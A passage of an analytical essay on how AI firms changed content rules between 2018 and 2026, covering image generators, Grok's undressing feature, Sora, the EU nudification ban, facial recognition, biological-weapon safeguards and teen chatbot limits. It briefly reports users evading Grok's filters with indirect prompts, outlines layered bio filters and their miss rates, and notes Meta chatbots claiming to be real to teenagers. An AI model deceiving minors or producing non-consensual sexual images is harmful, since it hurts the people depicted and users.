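OpenAI published no equivalent figures for DALL-E 3, so these cannot be used to judge whether the controls had improved. The system was far from precise in difficult cases, where it refused about a fifth of acceptable requests for violent, abusive or hateful images. Precision also matters more for some rules than for others. A good filter can help distinguish a swastika in a history lesson from one on a propaganda poster. But OpenAI could already block nearly all images of public figures in 2023, and it allowed them in 2025 because it had come to value such pictures more, as Jang fairly openly acknowledged.

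In her favour, OpenAI had used similar reasoning before Grok could make images, when it replaced DALL-E 2's broad training filters with narrower ones. OpenAI also decided in February 2025 to have ChatGPT refuse fewer topics, which suggests a wider change of policy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* connected that decision to the new image rules.

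Outside observers put more weight on competition and politics. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* attributed the looser rules partly to xAI, whose newer Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images, and partly to American pressure on companies to be "less woke". Willison (2025), commenting on Jang's post, wrote that OpenAI had seemed to push San Francisco's values on the whole world when it had the only models worth using, and that the growing number of developers had ended that.

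The order of events fits the competitive explanation, but OpenAI waited seven months, which is a long time if it was losing users over the rule. It also didn't copy everything that made Grok popular. A political explanation would account for the timing better. Trump had returned to the White House in January 2025, and the election that had made fake pictures of candidates so worrying was over. If politics was the main cause, OpenAI and xAI were responding to the same political conditions rather than to each other.

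xAI probably made the decision easier, because OpenAI would no longer be the first big company to take the blame for realistic pictures of politicians. There is no internal document to confirm this, unlike in the case of Google's response to ChatGPT. Nor does the popularity of the new image generator settle the matter. OpenAI claimed a million new users in one hour, but much of the excitement was about pictures in Studio Ghibli's style, which did not depend on the rule about public figures.

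### Google's return to images of people, and Grok Imagine

Google let Gemini generate images of people again from late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. Gemini still refused to make photorealistic images of identifiable people. In July 2025 Google let subscribers turn a photograph into a short video with sound, and in August it added an editor that could put users or their friends into invented scenes. These tools made images of real private individuals, which Google had tried to avoid in early 2024. Google had promised to restore images of people when it paused them, so it could have done so without a rival's release. Better technology and demand for photo editing could explain much of the other loosening.

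xAI went further with sexual content. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, which makes images and turns them into short videos, with a "spicy" setting that allowed partial nudity. A reporter for The Verge chose this setting for pictures of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity. A year earlier, Grok had responded to Goldman's request for a nude picture of Swift by dressing her.

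### The plan for adult content in ChatGPT

That same month, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted the temptation to add a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, though it would "juice growth". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for age-verified adults.

Altman presented the plan as a matter of principle, saying he wanted to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). An expert on dating chatbots gave a commercial reason in O'Brien (2025), *Dating chatbot expert*, saying that ChatGPT's subscriptions were not earning much and erotic content would bring in quick money.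 Other companies were already selling sexual chatbots, so competitors probably had some influence, though not necessarily Grok in particular. But that October Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said Microsoft would not offer erotica.

OpenAI missed launch dates for ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reported that the company's advisers had warned that users could become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. It also reported that errors in the age checks could have let millions of children see explicit material. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in late March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described objections from staff, investors and advisers.

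OpenAI's own reasons were that it wanted more research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and to concentrate on other products, according to TechSpot. The second reason is plausible because OpenAI had also closed its video app, Sora, that week. In September, the adult mode still had no launch date and the old limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a launch by early December.

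OpenAI held back from offering sexual content even though Grok had offered it for months. A rival's looser rule did not force OpenAI to loosen its own, at least when its staff, advisers and investors all had reasons to object. Holding back was also easier because no users relied on the feature yet.

### Which rules moved and which did not

The main rules changed at different times:

| Content | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
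|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Blocked in October 2023; allowed from March 2025 unless they opt out | Allowed from August 2024 | Avoided in February 2024; realistic images still refused that August |
| Private people | Edits of uploaded faces allowed from September 2022; photographs of children excluded in March 2025 | No detailed public rules in August 2024 | Avoided in February 2024; edits of users' photographs promoted from August 2025 |
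| Sexual content | Images blocked throughout; erotic conversations planned in October 2025 and shelved in March 2026 | Some nudity blocked in August 2024; partial nudity allowed from August 2025 | Explicit images blocked in February 2024 |
| Hateful symbols | Some filtered out of training data in October 2023; allowed in neutral contexts from March 2025 | Inconsistent in August 2024 | Unclear |
| Living artists' styles | Refused in October 2023 and March 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
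| Sexual images of children | Banned throughout | Banned throughout | Banned throughout |

OpenAI loosened its rules on public figures and hateful symbols on the same day, which suggests a general change in its thinking about offence and satire. OpenAI may have kept its rule on living artists because artists were objecting loudly to AI companies' use of their work. Politicians had less reason to oppose the new rule on public figures, since people already drew cartoons of them.

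OpenAI has since kept at least part of its old caution about real people. Its *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, classed political and sexual deepfakes as violations of OpenAI's rules but did not announce a return to the blanket ban on public figures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeated that position. When OpenAI tested the newer model with requests designed to produce forbidden images, 1.09% succeeded, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, a difference that could be due to chance.

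The companies that loosened their other rules all kept their bans on sexual images of children, although they faced the same competitors and the same politics. Their looser rules were therefore choices about particular kinds of content. This does not show whether competition or politics drove those choices, since criminal law would probably have kept the ban in place under either kind of pressure. A ban also does not guarantee enforcement, as the scandal over Grok undressing people in photographs soon showed.

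To protect children, OpenAI was willing to refuse more legitimate requests. It tuned the filter that looks for children in uploaded photographs to treat doubtful cases as children. In OpenAI's tests, the filter recognised 97% of the realistic images of children, but about one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, such as a young-looking adult. In November 2026 the company released another tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

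## Tighter rules for sexualised images and real people's likenesses, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI promised that users of its video app would need studios' permission to use their characters. Four months later ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched a video generator that readily made videos of Spider-Man and Tom Cruise, so OpenAI's stricter rule had not become a minimum for the industry. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok after users had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them from photographs of real people. Studios, governments and public anger pushed these companies to tighten their rules, and there is little sign that any of them was copying a competitor.

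### Sora 2 and the studios

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing short AI-generated clips. Sora would not show recognisable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, and users could decide who was allowed to make videos of them. This was stricter than OpenAI's rule for still pictures, which since March had let ChatGPT draw public figures unless they opted out. But anyone could use a studio's fictional characters in Sora until the studio objected.

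Users were soon sharing videos of cartoon characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants as a dictator giving a speech. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios had warned their clients to opt out and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, said that OpenAI, not the copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. The threat of lawsuits was credible because studios had recently sued other companies over AI images and videos.

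Three days after the launch, Sam Altman said Sora would switch to an opt-in system, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. He modelled it on the rule Sora already had for people. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had spent a lot of time discussing the issue before the launch, so the original rule was deliberate.

The rule for people also had a gap, because it did not protect the dead at first. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted such videos only after families' estates and an actors' union objected, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

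The opt-in rule briefly seemed to benefit OpenAI. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company. But Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing the app. The Disney deal ended before either company had paid the other, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Stricter rules may have contributed to Sora's decline, since eWeek described playing with favourite characters as one of its most popular uses. People may also have tired of the app. OpenAI gave a different reason for closing it, telling Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on research for robotics. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that the company also dropped its plans to add video generation to ChatGPT.

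### Seedance 2.0 repeats the dispute

ByteDance launched its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, while Sora was still running. Users quickly made videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob. The Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted one of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting in a wasteland. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the *Deadpool* films, responded that "it's likely over for us", as quoted in Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026).

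Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter the day after the launch, accusing it of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney's characters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On 16 February ByteDance promised to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026) reported that the company was rushing to block celebrity deepfakes as well as famous characters.

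This did not satisfy the studios. Later that week the MPA sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, asking for "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA argued that infringement was built into the product, because ByteDance had trained the model on studios' films without permission and launched it without safeguards. In March the European Union's IP Helpdesk noted in *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) that ByteDance had still not explained what it would change.

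ByteDance therefore loosened its rules as OpenAI had first done, instead of starting from the corrected rule. It went further than OpenAI, which had required living people's consent in Sora from the beginning. ByteDance almost certainly knew about the dispute over Sora, but it may have expected most of its users to be in China, or thought that a few days of viral videos were worth some letters of complaint.

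Both companies then moved in the same direction, but this is poor evidence that one influenced the other, because both faced the same studios and the same threat of lawsuits. If the studios stopped enforcing their copyrights, neither company's promise would give the other much reason to stay strict.

### How Grok came to undress people

xAI had allowed partial nudity in Grok's images and videos since August 2025. On 29 December, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to remove women's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. One user turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

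For years, websites had offered to undress people in photographs. But Grok was part of a major social network and posted its pictures there, where the woman in the photograph and people who knew her might see them. X put the responsibility on its users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

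### Estimates of the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the non-profit that had tested image generators before the 2024 election. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days and used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. Roughly 100 of the sampled images (about 0.5%) were sexualised and probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

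If the sample was random, chance could have moved the first estimate by only about 1% and the second by about 20%. The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The category included pictures of people in bikinis, and the CCDH did not assess whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, so 3 million is not a count of victims or illegal images.

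The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million in 11 days, or about 180,000 a day. The similarity of the two estimates suggests that the scale is right, even if people would disagree about whether many individual pictures are sexualised.

### What xAI restricted, and when

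On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January, xAI added technical limits on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature where it was illegal.

| Product | Launch of the looser rule | Company's response | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | Promises an opt-in system for characters | 3 |
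| Seedance 2.0 | 12 February 2026 | Promises stronger safeguards without details | 4 |
| Grok | 29 December 2025 | Limits photo editing to paying users | 11 |
| Grok | 29 December 2025 | Restricts edits that undress real people | 16 |

Disney had lawyers ready to write to ByteDance within a day, while most of the women in Grok's pictures had no comparable organisation to act for them. This probably explains some of the difference in speed. Musk's preference for fewer restrictions may explain more of it, and Grok's feature also came out during the holidays.

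### Whether the restrictions worked

X was slow to remove the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X deleted a post, people could still open the image through its direct address.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, including some of celebrities and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were obviously artificial, while others looked like photographs. Users had learned to get past the filters by indirectly describing what they wanted, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

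WIRED's findings show that the filters had gaps, but not how often they failed. Its reporters were looking for examples, whereas the CCDH had sampled everything Grok posted, so the dozens of images in June are not comparable with the millions in January. The restrictions may have reduced the number greatly even if determined users could still get around them. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI might have broken federal law by failing to build in protections from the start, and that he had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

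InternetUA also reported that ChatGPT immediately blocked requests of this kind, but it gave no figures. The size of the gap between the two products is unknown, because OpenAI's tests of its image models covered many kinds of forbidden image and xAI has published nothing comparable.

### How governments responded

Some countries, including Malaysia, banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Such a ban gives a company a clear reason to tighten its rules, because doing so can get its users back. Once the ban ends, the company has less reason to stay strict unless the government keeps checking.

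In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September Ofcom (2026) warned all technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

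*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent. The American law, the Take It Down Act, dates from May 2025, so the Grok scandal cannot have caused it. Removal rules also do not restrict the tools that make the images. Shultz and colleagues criticise European law for acting only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to find the pictures, and a 48-hour deadline solves neither problem.

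American states have sued over Grok's design. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, arguing that they had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they built and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). About a week later New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

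No court has yet ruled on these claims, but in May SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok. Rivals considering a similar feature can now see what it might cost them.

### The European ban

The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudification" tools in June 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. The ban covers any AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

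A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards. The rules call for measures such as training the model to refuse, classifying content and detecting abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Companies like xAI and OpenAI must therefore meet a minimum standard for safeguards whatever their rivals do, and they cannot defend a tool that undresses people by pointing to a competitor's that does the same.

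Enforcement has been weak so far. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The only one that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). This suggests that the law works better when the operator is in Europe.

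Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, also uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing her without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main protection was a box or warning asking users to confirm they had consent.

This test cannot prove that the sites broke the law, because the woman did not exist and the ban protects identifiable people. But using a real photograph would have meant either harming someone or finding a volunteer, whose consent would have made the picture legal. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or creating a legal way to test the sites with donated pictures.

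Some governments are not ready to enforce the law. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for doing so. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

### Whether the whole industry tightened

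Among the large companies, only xAI changed its rules. OpenAI already prohibited sexual deepfakes, so it had no looser rule to correct. No major competitor appears to have copied Grok's undressing feature during the weeks when it was very heavily used. Unlike the five firms in the earlier illustration, xAI's rivals did not loosen their rules when xAI did, and outside pressure led xAI to partly reverse its change.

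Legal risk explains this better than the competitors' good example does. In many places, digitally undressing someone in a photograph without consent was already illegal or about to become so, and OpenAI or Google would have faced the same lawsuits over such pictures. Competition has had more effect where the harm is less obvious, as with pictures of politicians.

The small services did not tighten their rules. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a new user typically needs only an email address and gets the first few pictures free. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Alibaba publishes Qwen with open weights, so it cannot cut off the sites' access.

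Politicians have also been targets. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. The 50 include members whose names appeared in search results for pages that might never have held a picture. The researchers found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a person's biography or portrait.

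### Pressure on payment companies and app stores

Nudification sites still depend on ordinary businesses. Mantzarlis found that they used services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. When the ban took effect, the European Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they were keeping such tools from spreading. Austria's Green party criticised Google, Visa and Mastercard (Grüne, 2026).

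Shultz and colleagues propose making this pressure compulsory. App stores, payment companies, hosting companies and domain registrars should have a legal duty to check whom they serve, they argue, and search engines should drop every result for a website once the authorities have seized it. This could work against a business that needs customers to find and pay it, even if its owners are abroad. It would do little about someone who downloads an open model and alters photographs at home, because that person doesn't need an app store or a credit card.

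## Three other norms that tightened: facial recognition, biological misuse and minors, 2018 to 2026

Lawsuits and governments did more than competitors to tighten the rules on sexualised images. Competitors may have had more influence on facial recognition, biological weapons and teenagers' use of chatbots, where companies also became stricter. Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of facial recognition to the police. But smaller suppliers kept selling it, and by 2026 Meta had written software to recognise faces through its glasses.

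### Facial recognition and the police

In 2018 American police departments could buy facial recognition from some of the largest technology companies. Amazon's service, Rekognition, compared a photograph of a face with a collection of others. That May the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon was quietly selling Rekognition to the police. When the ACLU tested the service in July, Rekognition wrongly identified 28 members of Congress as criminal suspects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police*. Amazon kept selling it to the police for almost two more years.

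Google was the first large company to hold back facial recognition. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) dates the decision to 13 December 2018. Google announced it near the end of a blog post mostly about diabetic eye disease and other projects in Asia. It wrote that "unlike some other companies" it had chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Google had never launched such a product, so no customer lost anything. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did not follow for almost 18 months.

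IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their facial recognition businesses after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the country. On Monday 8 June IBM announced that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On Wednesday Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year and asked Congress for stronger rules, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). On Thursday Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place", according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon* (2020).

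The protests probably explain why all three companies acted that month, and IBM's announcement probably explains why the other two acted that week. The companies may have responded to the protests separately, as people in Weber's example each put up an umbrella when it rains. But the protests had been going on for two weeks, and the announcements came two days and then one day apart. *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem* (Meyer and Murray, 2020) described each company as following the one before. IBM cited bias and Microsoft cited human rights, while Amazon gave no specific reason, according to MeriTalk. Amazon may mainly have wanted to avoid being the last to act.

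Congress had passed no national law by May 2021, and Amazon extended its ban indefinitely. However, the police could still buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a searchable database.

Amazon did not return to the police market even though Clearview was selling there. In the earlier illustration, firms loosened their rules when too few rivals were strict, but Amazon apparently did not need every supplier to join it. Police contracts were probably a tiny part of its business, so it lost little by leaving them to others, whereas Clearview would have lost most of its customers. The norm therefore lasted among companies that could easily afford it, and it affected the police much less than one might expect from the famous companies that adopted it.

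### Meta's deleted faceprints and its glasses

Meta used facial recognition on Facebook to suggest whom to tag in users' photographs. According to Digital Trends, the company shut this system down in 2021 after criticism from privacy advocates and regulators, and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the measurements it used to recognise each face. Meta also settled two cases over face data, for $650 million with users in Illinois and $1.4 billion with the state of Texas, according to Chase Tactical's *Meta Quietly Added Facial-Recognition Tech to Smart Glasses*.

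In October 2024 Meta brought back face recognition for narrower purposes, to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help users recover their accounts. By early 2025 it was also discussing a feature for its Ray-Ban glasses, called "Name Tag" internally, that would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Mark Zuckerberg wanted the feature partly to set the glasses apart from rival devices, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report.

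In an internal document from May 2025, Meta planned to launch face recognition on its smart glasses "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups it expected to attack the feature would be busy with other concerns, according to *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* (Roth, 2026). The document is unusually direct evidence that a company saw its own restraint as a response to critics and expected to drop it once they were distracted.

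In June 2026 WIRED found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature in the app that controls Meta's smart glasses (Campbell, 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). The software could turn a face into a biometric signature, compare it with others stored on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to a match. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and parts of the system had been in it since January. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

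Publicity therefore still worked, at least for a while. But deleting a billion faceprints had not stopped Meta from building a new facial recognition system. The old one only saved Facebook's users from typing a friend's name, while the new one could help sell glasses, so following the stricter rule had become more expensive.

### How safeguards against biological misuse work

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models with the basic protections it calls ASL-2. Under these, it trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. That month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Eight weeks later, OpenAI activated its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the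 web and run code.

Both companies use several layers of protection because training a model to refuse is not enough. OpenAI asked 16 specialists, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, to try to get forbidden information out of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that when the company later ran a set of their hardest prompts, training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time, which leaves the other layers to deal with the remaining 12%.

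Other AI models therefore check conversations as they happen. In ChatGPT Agent, a fast filter picks out anything to do with biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the reply. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 96% of the biology conversations. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer real threats. It was also building a programme to give vetted scientists fuller answers on legitimate topics, though not on weapons.

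The companies try to quickly detect anything that gets past their safeguards. OpenAI combines automated scans with human review, bans people who seek help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police. Both companies also pay outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably bypass the safeguards on many questions.

Anthropic's safeguards also cover theft, since a thief could run a stolen model without any filters. The company uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, copying them under that limit would take a long time, giving Anthropic more chance to notice.

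Anthropic reported that the extra protection from its filters required only moderately more computing power. Filters also inconvenience users when they block harmless questions.

### Whether OpenAI copied Anthropic

Both companies adopted the new safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic was still unsure whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, and OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decisions are similar enough to suggest that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's.

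ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, gives another reason to suspect this. It found that ChatGPT Agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold in April. If the model's abilities had hardly changed, something else must explain why OpenAI classified it differently in July. Anthropic's announcement in May is one candidate. OpenAI may also have waited until its safeguards were ready.

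However, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed to tests on which the new model did much better. On one set of ten hard biology questions, the model got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few to settle the argument, but a company already near its threshold might reasonably have taken the result as a warning.

The preparations are better evidence than the launch dates. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards built on more than a year of work, so it must have started well before Opus 4 came out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic also decided early to implement the standard, while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require it. Similar test results are therefore the most likely main cause. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to act without proof, but OpenAI could hardly have built its safeguards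 in response in eight weeks.

Law is a weaker explanation. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after both launches. The companies could anticipate those obligations, but their own safety frameworks already called for these safeguards.

Google and xAI took similar steps that August. Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached a warning level for help with such weapons, and xAI described filters against biological and chemical weapons in its model card for Grok 4. Four developers had acted in about three months, which again fits the explanation that their models reached similar abilities at about the same time. Anthropic had hoped its report would help others build similar protections, and its Race to the Top theory would predict that effect, but the dates do not show that the report helped.

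Developers of open-weight models could not follow in the same way, because they cannot run filters on other people's computers or ban anyone for misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* recommended OpenAI's approach to other developers, including its continuous monitoring, which works only if the developer runs the model.

The change has lasted more than a year among the closed developers. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 did not need them, but it has had less reason to do so with each later model. Fable 5, its public model of mid-2026, still had limits on sensitive biology. The danger that prompted the safeguards has grown, so nobody yet knows whether the companies would keep them without that danger.

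### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and for several years teenagers could talk to them with few restrictions. Character.AI built its business on such characters. Meta put them in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where children as young as 13 could use them. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews products for children, found that Meta's chatbots regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real and sometimes helped plan dangerous activities. In August 2025 Reuters reported that some of Meta's characters had held romantic conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls*.

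Deaths and the lawsuits that followed them then led several companies to tighten their rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. The changes began within weeks:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Announces parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta | Promises to let parents turn off chats with AI characters |
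| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI | Starts estimating users' ages |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta | Announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

OpenAI faced conflicting pressure over how warm its chatbot should be. Earlier that August, users had complained that its new model, GPT-5, was muted and emotionless, and the company had changed it. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) pointed out that Raine's parents blamed the same conversational warmth for encouraging their son. By estimating users' ages, OpenAI could restrict teenagers without making the chatbot colder for everyone else.

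OpenAI also hoped to be less strict with adults. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the system to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content. OpenAI shelved that plan two months later, which removed one of its commercial reasons for the age checks. It still kept the checks and the stricter rule for teenagers, and in August it extended the protections that depend on the checks.

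Character.AI went furthest, immediately limiting under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planning to end such chats completely by 25 November, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban affected about 2 million of its 20 million users. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and called its decision more conservative than its peers' policies. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, connected the decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children.

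Character.AI's chief executive hoped the ban would raise the bar for other companies, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters three months later, but a New Mexico trial due to start within weeks explains the timing better than Character.AI's example does. Meta's lawyers were trying to keep testimony about its chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). Meta was also facing investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and Texas.

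Meta gave neither reason. In an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), it wrote that it was building a better version of the characters and would restore teenagers' access, with the promised parental controls, when that version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. In October 2026 Meta let parents see the topics their children raised in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

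OpenAI also let teenagers keep using ChatGPT, but it removed much of what makes a chatbot a companion. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI automatically applies this version to anyone it estimates to be under 18, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie.

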